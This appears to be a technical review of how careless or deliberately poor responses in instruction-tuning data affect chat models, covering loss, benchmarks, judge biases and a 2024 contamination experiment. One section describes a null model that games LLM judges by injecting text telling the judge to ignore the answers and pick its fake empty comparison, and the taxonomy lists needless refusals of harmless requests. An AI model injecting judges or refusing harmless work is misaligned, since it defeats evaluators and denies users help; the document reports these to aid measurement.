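# Low-quality and deliberately poor responses in instruction-tuning data: their effects, detection and repair

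## Instruction tuning and how bad responses get into the data

Instruction tuning is the stage of training at which a language model learns to answer requests. Developers train the model on a dataset of example requests paired with responses, which it learns to imitate. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. If the dataset contains careless, clipped or false responses, the model is likely to produce some like them. The size of the effect is less obvious. In one 2024 trial, sloppy responses made up a fifth of the dataset and did damage far out of proportion to their number.

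### What the model learns from an example

Instruction tuning starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the beginning of a web page, a book or a computer program, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This training gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering. Given the question "Why is my sourdough loaf so dense?", it may continue with three more baking questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, a paper on building instruction-tuning datasets cheaply, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) take the view that most of a model's ability comes from this earlier training, and that instruction tuning mainly gets the model to draw on what it already has and present it well.

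A good response to the sourdough question might run to four or five paragraphs, on how to recognise dough that has risen too little, how to test the starter and what temperature to aim for. After the last word comes a special token that marks the end of the response. During training, the software runs the model over the request and the response together and reads off, at each position in the response, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. From these probabilities it computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

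$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response (the end marker is $y_T$), and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. A token that the model assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to lower the loss across many examples, which raises the probability of each response token given the request and the response so far. The sum usually leaves out the request's tokens because the aim is to train the model to write responses.

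The formula has no term for quality, so a token from a sloppy answer counts as much as a token from an expert's. The sum also includes the end marker, so the model learns where responses stop as well as what they contain. Training on a dataset full of one-paragraph answers therefore raises the probability of stopping after one paragraph. Kaur and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bai and others in which the typical length of the tuning examples seemed to limit how long a model's answers could be while remaining useful.

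### Kinds of bad response

"Bad response" covers several faults that have little in common except that a developer would not want the model to copy them. Suppose the request is again "Why is my sourdough loaf so dense?" and the developer wants a full explanation.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Competent, but a paragraph or less where the developer wanted more | "It probably hasn't risen enough. Give the dough longer, somewhere warmer." |
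| Junk | Deliberately sloppy and unhelpful, whatever its length | "Bread is tricky and there are loads of reasons, so maybe change some stuff and see." |
| Irrelevant | Answers some other request | "Sourdough has long been a speciality of San Francisco." |
| False | Reads well but is untrue | "Salt is what makes dough rise, so double the salt." |
| Garbled | Broken or corrupted text | "Your loaf loaf is dens becau the starter /div the the" |
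| Needless refusal | Declines a harmless request | "I'm sorry, but I can't give advice about food." |

Unlike the others in this list, the short response is bad only relative to what the developer set out to build, and plenty of bakers would prefer it. The false response is probably the hardest to catch, because it has the tone and structure of a good answer. Real examples also combine these flaws.

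The contamination rate is the share of training examples with a bad response. It is different from "benchmark contamination", the leak of test questions into training data. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on models that write code, uses a much broader definition of training-data quality issues, which includes benchmark contamination and dataset-wide faults such as repetition and lack of variety. A dataset can therefore be poor without containing a bad response. Responses can also become wrong with age. In the review's example, code that calls urllib2, a Python 2 library, was correct when it was written but fails under Python 3.

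### Where bad responses come from

Some datasets consist of responses that people were paid to write. This is expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to hurry. Kaur and colleagues cite an estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, took 20,000 hours of human work. They call careless writers "shirkers" and expect a fair number of them wherever a developer crowdsources without quality control.

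The word blames the worker, which is only partly fair, because a conscientious person can still turn in a short or wrong answer when given too little time, inadequate training or shifting instructions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI companies, which includes writing example responses. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so discontented workers may be over-represented, but individual accounts describe similar problems. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023)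 reports a complaint by Ed Stackhouse, who had worked for the data company Appen, that people checking the answers of Google's Bard chatbot could get two minutes for something that needed 15. A contractor writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, described instructions that changed drastically without warning, and a company that shortened the time it would pay for at the full rate.

The fullest public account of outright fraud concerns Scale AI, a large supplier of human-made training data. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into…*. Between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of what Scale called spam in the documents, which covered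 gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by a GPT model. A former manager who approved contributors' work told Inc. that nobody checked that contributors had the degrees clients asked for, and that there were too few staff to track down the spammers. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some of those Scale caught came back by disguising their location. Scale disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. The documents concern what contributors submitted, and how much of it Google trained on is not public.

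Vetting also does not guarantee that the person who passed the entry test is the one writing the responses. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on platforms of this type, in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone elsewhere to do the work and splits the wage.

The most commonly reported shortcut in recent coverage is having a chatbot do the job. The practice goes back at least to 2023, when researchers at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, hired 44 people on the gig-work site Mechanical Turk to summarise 16 extracts from medical papers. They ran the summaries through a detector they had trained to recognise ChatGPT's output (Slashdot, *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*) and estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work (Equity Mates, in a post of the same title).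 The sample was small and the task suits a chatbot unusually well, so the figure does not generalise to other kinds of data work.

The practice has persisted, though. In July 2026 New Scientist found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks in breach of the rules, according to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian-language summary of the investigation. Two months later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for the same thing. One contractor said that it happens "all the time". Under an internal guide, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources,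 says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

Much of the work described in Cox's report is rating and criticising a chatbot's answers. Developers typically use this feedback in later stages of training, so the report is not a measure of bad responses in instruction-tuning data. One interviewee, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were also rating. Other workers offer less protection against a badly written response, because each response usually has one writer and enters the dataset unchanged unless a reviewer stops it.

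Chatbot text is not bad in itself. Many open datasets consist almost entirely of it by design. Their makers use a teacher model, a stronger model that writes the training responses and often the requests too. The best-known example is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples from 2023. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer does harm when the answer is wrong or thin, or when the client is paying for knowledge the chatbot lacks.

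When a teacher model writes the responses, the risk is more uniform because its habitual mistakes and omissions recur across the whole dataset. Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of a better teacher by training Mistral-7B separately on two sets of answers to the same thousand Alpaca requests, one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and one from the newer GPT-4-Turbo. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with reference answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 10% with the GPT-4 data and 20% with the GPT-4-Turbo data. GPT-4 was among the strongest models available in early 2023, and few people would have called its answers bad, so responses that are fine by the standard of their day can still limit a student model.

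Other datasets are scraped. ShareGPT, for instance, consists of conversations that people had with a chatbot and then shared online. Nobody wrote these replies as training examples, so they include refusals, replies to half-finished questions, and answers that make sense only given something the user said earlier.

Finally, mishandling can spoil a good response. Scraping web pages can leave markup in the text. A script that pairs requests with responses can slip by one row, so that every later response is matched to the wrong request. The effect of truncation depends on which step causes it. If a teacher model hits its output limit in mid-sentence and the software then adds an end marker, the example trains the model to stop in mid-sentence. If the training software cuts an overlong example, the end marker is usually lost too, so the model trains on a long answer without learning how to finish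 one.

### The puzzle of large open datasets

Base models trained on big public datasets such as ShareGPT, Alpaca, and the human-written OpenAssistant and Dolly became chat models that scored poorly. Much smaller curated sets, such as the thousand examples LIMA used in 2023, did surprisingly well. Kaur and colleagues describe the big datasets' poor results as a persistent puzzle in the field. Without those results, bad responses in the data might have remained a minor concern.

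Researchers first suspected that open instruction-tuning data lacked variety, but UltraChat, a synthetic collection of 1.5 million conversations built with careful tracking of the diversity of its topics and wording, did not improve results much. Another possibility was that instruction tuning has only a limited effect. Gudibande and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model's basic capabilities come from its earlier training and that imitating a stronger chatbot will not supply them. That is probably right, but it does not explain why the same base model can evidently do much better than it did with open data. The French company Mistral's own tuned version of Mistral-7B, made by instruction tuning alone according to Kaur and colleagues, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval. The same base model reached 8.6% when trained on all of Alpaca and 36.7% when trained on 4,000 examples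 from the *Instruct-SkillMix* method.

That left the uneven quality of the data, for which workers who shirked were a natural explanation in crowd-written datasets. They cannot explain Alpaca's result in this comparison, because GPT-4 had written the answers. Alpaca's requests were partly to blame. With the same teacher model, a thousand examples built around more demanding requests beat a thousand from Alpaca by 15% to 10% with the older GPT-4, and by 27% to 20% with GPT-4-Turbo. A weak result from a large dataset is therefore poor evidence about the quality of its responses. To measure the effect of bad responses, an experimenter has to keep the requests the same and make only the answers worse.

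## Measuring length, win rates and conversation scores

Published studies compare models trained on good answers with models trained on spoiled ones mainly by the average length of their answers and their scores on three chat benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and WildBench. Another language model grades the answers in all three. The benchmarks are cheap to run and predict fairly well which of two models people will prefer. But their scores also change for reasons unrelated to the training data, sometimes by more than the effect a dataset builder is looking for.

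### Average response length

Length is the mean number of characters in a model's answers to a fixed set of requests. Measuring it needs no judge, and short training examples affect it directly. Kaur and colleagues use AlpacaEval's requests. Their models trained on four separate samples of clean data averaged between 2,657 and 2,835 characters per answer, so a drop of several hundred would stand out.

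Mean length can hide how much a model's answers vary. A model that writes half its answers in 500 characters and half in 3,000 has the same mean as one that always writes 1,750, but only the first has learned a clipped style that it sometimes uses. A histogram shows the difference. Counting the answers that hit the software's output limit also helps, because a model that hasn't learned when to stop will look thorough on average.

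### AlpacaEval and the win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests, which its makers took from several older datasets, and a stored answer to each from a reference model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model answers the same requests. For each one, the software puts the two answers into a prompt in random order and asks a judge model, again GPT-4 Turbo, which is better. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, the software does not simply record the judge's choice. It reads off the probability $p_i$ that the judge gave to the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average over all $N = 805$ requests:

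$$W = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

The reference model scores 50% against itself by construction. A confident loss counts as zero toward the win rate, whether the answer was disappointing or gibberish.

A win rate means little without the name of the reference model. Alpaca-7B, an early tuned model, scored 26.5% in the first version of AlpacaEval, where the reference was OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The same model scored 2.6% in version 2.0, which used a different reference.

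### Taking length out of the win rate

Judge models tend to prefer long answers. To see how much this matters, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) ran the same models once as normal, once with an instruction to be concise, and once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw / length-controlled win rate | Normal: raw / length-controlled | Detailed: raw / length-controlled |
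|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

One sentence about answer length in the prompt was enough to raise GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 23% to 64%. This complicates studies of bad responses, because short training examples shorten a model's answers and would lower its raw win rate even if the answers were otherwise just as good. The length-controlled win rate estimates how the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long.

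The method is a logistic regression on the judge's preferences. Let $z_m$ be the tested model's answer to request $x$ and $z_b$ the reference answer. The regression predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers $z_m$:

$$q = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\right)$$

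Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts any number into a probability. The model term is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across requests, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the judge's preference for length in this comparison. The tanh function flattens at both ends, so the thousandth extra character counts for less than the first. In the request term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request, and the $\psi$ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so the two win rates still add up to 100%.

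Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold these fixed and fit the remaining terms for each model separately, which means that a new entry leaves older scores alone. Finally they set the length term to zero and average what is left:

$$W_{LC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

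For example, suppose the model term is −0.5, the request term is 0, $\phi$ is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the reference. The length term is then tanh(−1), or about −0.76, so the sum is −1.26 and the predicted chance of a win is 22%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction can also reverse a conclusion about training data. Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo answer two sets of a thousand Alpaca requests, one chosen at random and the other made up of those whose original responses were longest. Training on the longest-response set gave a higher raw win rate than training on the random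 set (35.2% against 20.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (19.6% against 23.5%).

When short answers lose, the regression cannot distinguish the effect of their length from that of poor quality, which matters for bad responses in particular. In an extreme test, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters except where an answer was much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed nearly all the losses to length. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small lowered the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A model that has learned to stop in mid-sentence produces fairly similar answers, so the length-controlled win rate could overstate its quality.

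The correction also estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, but users get the short answers the model actually wrote. If the developer wanted full explanations, brevity is part of the damage, and length control removes some of that damage from the score. I would read a length-controlled win rate only alongside the raw win rate and the average length.

### MT-Bench and its coarser scale

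*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, coding and maths. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the conversation score is the mean of the 160 marks. In the original tests, the base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, its instruction-tuned versions Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B scored 4.53 and 6.39, and GPT-4 scored 8.99.

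The scale is good at detecting a collapse in quality, and the follow-ups can expose a model that ignores earlier turns. It tends to miss small differences, because the judge scores each answer without a rival to compare it with, so two answers of somewhat different quality can both get an 8, and there are only 80 conversations to average over. If the marks had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the score would be about 0.16 with 160 independent marks. The two marks from each conversation are probably correlated, which would push the error towards 0.22.

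*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well benchmarks separate 20 leading models. The researchers resampled each benchmark's judgments 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model, then counted the pairs of models whose intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 83.2%. Strong models score close together near the top of MT-Bench's scale, so the contrast may be milder for small models, but it is still visible. When Kaur and colleagues switched to GPT-4-Turbo's answers to Alpaca requests, the win rate roughly doubled, while the MT-Bench score rose by less than 0.2. The MT-Bench scores for four samples of a single clean dataset differed by as much.

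### WildBench and the size of a defeat

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws 1,024 tasks from a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, excluding tasks that every model consulted rated as easy. The requests average 978 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, which includes questions like "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. Each task comes with a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge, such as whether an essay reaches the length the user asked for.

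After completing the checklist, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer and picks one of five verdicts. "Much better" scores +1, "slightly better" +0.5, a tie 0, "slightly worse" −0.5 and "much worse" −1. The WildBench reward is the average of these scores, which published tables multiply by 100. A model that narrowly lost every comparison would score −50 and one that lost them all badly would score −100, while a count of wins would give both zero. The reward is therefore useful for checking whether a dataset's bad responses turn a model's mediocre answers into useless ones.

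WildBench normally averages results against three reference models of different strength. It can also count a narrow win as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, and a threshold of 500 best matched human votes. Kaur and colleagues used only the strongest reference, GPT-4-Turbo, and did not adjust for length. Their WildBench scores are therefore mostly well below zero and still reflect any preference the judge has for long answers.

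### How far chance can move a score

Kaur and colleagues' model trained on 2,000 clean examples had a length-controlled win rate of 31.6%. The 805 requests are only a sample of what people might ask, and another 805 would have given a somewhat different figure. If each request counts as a win or a loss, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.316 \times 0.684}{805}} \approx 0.016$$

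or about 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 28.4% to 34.8%. This is an approximation. The judge's preferences are probabilities, which vary a little less than straight wins and losses, and the length-controlled figure comes out of a regression. A more careful method is the bootstrap: draw 805 requests at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, recompute the win rate, and do this a thousand times to see how much it varies.

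If two models with win rates in this region answered different sets of requests, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.3 points, and the gap would have to reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Both models normally answer the same requests, which reduces the standard error because a hard request is often hard for both. Suppose model A beats the reference on 120 requests where model B loses to it, B beats it on 80 where A loses, and they get the same result on the other 605. The gap is 40 out of 805, or 5.0 points. The standard error of the paired differences is 1.7 points rather than 2.3, so the evidence for a real gap is noticeably stronger than it would be if the models' results were treated as independent.

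AlpacaEval's documentation reports that 150 requests were enough for a paired test to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models on an early leaderboard, where win rates ranged from 15% to 95%. Models trained on two versions of one dataset usually have much closer win rates.

### Noise from training

The calculation above treats the trained model as fixed. Retraining with the examples in a different order, or with other examples from the same source, will produce a slightly different model. Kaur and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. They trained Mistral-7B on four non-overlapping subsets of their synthetic data, each with 1,000 examples.

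| Examples | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 33.9% | 27.5% | 2,835 | 6.92 | −41.5 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 34.1% | 28.6% | 2,657 | 7.00 | −40.6 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 34.3% | 29.2% | 2,669 | 6.93 | −43.4 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 34.2% | 28.8% | 2,704 | 7.12 | −36.3 |

The length-controlled win rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This is less than the sampling error of 1.6 points because all four models answered the same 805 requests, so the choice of requests affected them similarly. WildBench scores varied more, with a spread of seven points between datasets that should be equivalent. Four runs are too few to estimate either figure precisely, and scores could well vary more between samples of a dataset of uneven quality.

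The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, mattered much more. Kaur and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested the model after each. The length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% after the first epoch to 30.8% after the last. Many developers would have stopped after the second epoch, when validation loss, the loss on examples held back from training, was lowest, but the win rate at that point was only 16.5%.

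Validation loss measures how probable the model finds a particular set of held-out responses. A model that trains for many epochs becomes overconfident about its wording, so the loss rises sharply wherever a held-out response is worded differently, even though the model's own answers can still be improving. Kaur and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint with the best length-controlled win rate on 100 held-out requests. This was the eleventh, which scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval. With only 100 requests, the held-out win rate was noisy, rising from 39.5% to 52.8% and falling back to 42.8% in consecutive epochs. The exact choice made little difference by then, because every checkpoint from the fifth onwards scored between 28.1% and 30.8% on AlpacaEval.

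### Training settings can reverse the result

Experimenters have to choose several training settings, including the number of epochs, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), the schedule by which the learning rate changes, and the batch size (the number of examples per adjustment). *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) surveyed studies that trained Llama-2-7B on a thousand general examples. These studies used 3 to 15 epochs and batch sizes from 8 to 128, mostly without giving a reason.

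To see whether this mattered, Moon and colleagues took two datasets of a thousand examples each: LIMA, a small curated set from 2023, and Alpaca-longest, the Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They picked two common values for each of the four settings and trained a model on each dataset under all 16 combinations. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers on three sets of test requests. Alpaca-longest came out better under at least five of the combinations and LIMA under at least two, so a researcher using common settings could have published either conclusion.

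The settings made a large difference even when the data stayed the same. On 180 test requests, one Llama model trained on LIMA beat another trained on the same examples with different settings by 146 to 27, with 7 ties. Which settings worked well also depended on the base model. With Alpaca-longest as the training data, one combination lost to the baseline settings by 75 to 96 on Llama but won by 129 to 45 on Mistral-7B.

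Moon and colleagues recommend trying a modest range of settings and reporting each dataset's best result. By that standard, Alpaca-longest was arguably the better of the two datasets, as earlier work had found. Moon and colleagues also found that training for 15 epochs usually beat the 3 used in most of the papers they surveyed, so many published comparisons may have involved undertrained models. Their advice to report the best result seems right, but the best of 16 noisy scores partly reflects luck. Each dataset therefore needs the same number of attempts, and the requests used to choose the settings should be different from those used for the final score.

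### Comparing a dataset before and after repair

A developer who fixes 400 bad responses in a set of 2,000 examples can check whether the work was worthwhile by comparing a model trained on the original set with one trained on the repaired set. Both should start from the same base model and answer the same test requests. The main difficulty is that the repair changes the amount of training as well as its quality.

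Deleting the 400 examples leaves 1,600, so the model trains on a fifth fewer examples in each epoch. A third model, trained after deleting 400 examples at random, is a useful control. If it improves as much as the repaired model, the improvement did not come from removing the bad responses in particular. Rewriting the responses increases the amount of training if the new ones are longer, since each response token adds a term to the loss. The developer can stop the repaired run early to match the total number of response tokens, or keep the number of epochs equal and let the tokens differ. Each choice leaves something unequal, so it is best to run both and check whether they support the same conclusion.

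Each version then needs several training runs, and three is a reasonable minimum. Each run should use a different random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements of training. More seeds reduce the noise from training but do little to reduce the noise from a limited number of test requests. If training noise is really as low as 0.7 points, money is better spent on more test requests after the first few runs. The developer should use the same rule to choose a checkpoint for both versions, and settle it before looking at the test scores.

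The judge can also compare the repaired model's answers directly with the original model's, without a reference model. A win rate of 50% then means the repair made no difference. This avoids the problem of both models losing almost every comparison with a much stronger reference.

### What judge models get wrong

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). This agreement is high, but the remaining errors are not random.

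A model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. When two similar answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude's in 24%. The test was demanding, as the answers were sometimes hard for a person to tell apart. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. AlpacaEval instead randomises the order, which balances out the bias over many requests.

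To test whether AI judges prefer longer answers, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. Human raters in AlpacaEval's data also favored length, choosing the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 68% for the original GPT-4 judge. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human raters 62% of the time, close to a single human rater's 66%. AlpacaEval's makers suspect that these results reflect crowd workers' haste more than what people really want.

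A judge may also favour its own family of models. This is a concern in instruction tuning, where a GPT-4 model often writes the training responses and another grades the result. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, but the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias. Dubois and colleagues later had three judges from different companies rank the same five models. All three produced the same order, and Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

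Kaur and colleagues checked their results with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. It gave their GPT-trained models higher scores than GPT-4 had, so favouritism by GPT-4 does not seem to explain their success. The broad ranking held, but close comparisons did not. The model trained on 2,000 examples beat the one trained on 4,000 by 31.6% to 29.8% with GPT-4 as the judge, but lost by 38.3% to 44.2% with Claude. When a repair helps under one judge but not another, its effect is too small or too dependent on the choice of judge to tell whether it helps.

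Language-model judges are worse at assessing correctness than style. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even on problems it could solve when asked separately. Showing it a reference solution cut the failures to 3. A dataset full of confident falsehoods could therefore do harm that barely changes a win rate, and detecting that harm requires questions with known answers.

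*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) describes "null models" that return the same text whatever the request. Replies that praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A more successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It told the judge to ignore the answers above, then supplied a fake request to output nothing and two fake, empty answers. The judge treated this as the real comparison and chose the null model. After automated tuning on requests from outside the benchmark, the reply reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% and an MT-Bench score of 9.55, both above the best genuine models of the time. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, which length control raised because the reply was short.

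A model is very unlikely to learn this trick from carelessly made training data. But the result shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that the model answered the questions, and reading fifty of its answers is a quick way to check.

### Benchmarks in use in 2026

AlpacaEval 2.0 remains the benchmark to use for comparison with the 2024 experiments on bad responses, but its leaderboard is out of date. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software company Klu, the official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and contains no leading models from 2025 or 2026. The toolkit added an optional GPT-4.1 judge in August 2025. Scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones, so a developer who switches also has to regrade the older model's answers. MT-Bench is older than AlpacaEval 2.0, but *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on a less biased judge model, still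 cites it and Chatbot Arena as established ways of evaluating chat models.

Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena, the human-voting site, better maintained. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard-Auto by using a language model to pick 500 demanding requests from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge writes its own solution first, then compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer on a five-point scale, with the two answers shown in both orders. In the researchers' test, the benchmark separated 87.4% of model pairs and cost about $20 per model. Lin and colleagues point out that more than 57% of its requests concern coding and debugging, which makes it a poor match for a dataset of general advice. Arena relies on thousands of human votes for each model, so it is too slow for testing successive versions of a dataset.

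Developers can judge a repair without a public ranking by testing the model before and after it on a few hundred private requests that resemble the intended use, and having two current judge models from different companies compare the responses. They will usually learn more from this than from a place on an old leaderboard.

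## What happened when a fifth of the responses were made short or sloppy

In August 2024, Kaur and colleagues ran the most direct test of how bad responses affect a model. They took two clean datasets of 2,000 examples, degraded a fifth of the responses in each, and trained the same base model on every version. Short responses lowered the length-controlled win rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. Junk responses lowered it by 12 points with one dataset. With the other, they produced a model that won less than 1% of its comparisons, which is the experiment's most striking result but also the hardest to trust.

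### Two datasets and four spoiled copies

Kaur's team's pipeline produced impressive but slightly "robotic" examples, and they wondered whether the unevenness of human writing might be useful. To test this, they generated a fifth of the responses with a different prompt, which asked for a shorter answer or a poor one.

The teacher model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote the requests and responses in both clean datasets. Each example had to exercise two skills, such as food knowledge and financial management, drawn at random from a list. The datasets differ in where that list came from.

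For the extracted-skills dataset, which Kaur and colleagues mark with "-D", GPT-4-Turbo read 5,200 examples from Alpaca and 1,000 from UltraChat, named the skills they called for, and grouped similar ones. The final list of 484 skills still had considerable overlap. For example, "creative writing", "creative writing skills" and "creative writing and storytelling" are separate entries. The researchers worried about inheriting the flaws of older datasets, so they also asked GPT-4-Turbo directly which skills matter and used that second list to create the listed-skills dataset.

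They then made two spoiled copies of each dataset, replacing 400 of the 2,000 responses in each copy and leaving the other 1,600 unchanged. In one copy, the replacements were short responses, which the teacher model wrote when told to answer in one paragraph. In the other, they were junk responses, meant to be sloppy and unhelpful but still long.

The base model was Mistral-7B v0.2. Training ran in batches of 64 examples for up to 15 epochs, or about 470 updates, so the model saw each bad response up to 15 times. The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on 100 held-out requests.

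### What the bad responses looked like

Kaur and colleagues print one example of each kind. In the short one, a novelist writing about a city dweller stranded in the forests of the Pacific Northwest asks for realistic survival tactics and ideas for how the character's new skills could reflect an emotional journey. The response is one four-sentence paragraph. It suggests building a shelter from branches, then navigating by the moss on trees, then making snares, and it links each to a stage of emotional growth. Navigating by moss is poor advice in a wet forest, but the response covers both parts of the request, and some novelists would be happy with it.

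In the junk example, a job applicant has to give a presentation on cultural sensitivity in global business and asks for a compelling introduction and main points. The response contains neither. It has only a suggestion to say that sensitivity helps people work together "or something like that", an admission of uncertainty about the details, and closing advice to "keep it vague". It is on topic, grammatical and harmless, so a filter for gibberish or offensive text would not remove it.

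In the printed sample, the short response has 630 characters and the junk response has 723, while clean responses in the two datasets average about 1,600. If the sample is typical, the junk responses were also short, so the junk condition tested brevity and sloppiness together.

### The results

| Training data (2,000 examples) | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench | WildBench |
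|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted skills, clean | 31.57% | 2,817 | 7.04 | −43.46 |
| Extracted skills, 20% short | 23.93% | 1,746 | 6.69 | −49.85 |
| Extracted skills, 20% junk | 0.77% | 1,104 | 5.01 | −47.50 |
| Listed skills, clean | 36.18% | 2,936 | 7.20 | −31.92 |
| Listed skills, 20% short | 31.61% | 2,336 | 7.32 | −32.27 |
| Listed skills, 20% junk | 24.60% | 2,435 | 6.90 | −47.50 |

The short training responses most clearly affected the length of the model's answers. With the extracted-skills dataset, the average answer shrank by 38%, which Kaur and colleagues round up to "almost halved". With the listed-skills dataset, it shrank by 20%. The win rate fell by 7.6 and 4.6 points respectively. Four models trained on separate clean samples had differed by less than 2 points in win rate and 200 characters in length, so the 7.6-point fall is very probably real and the 4.6-point fall probably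 is too.

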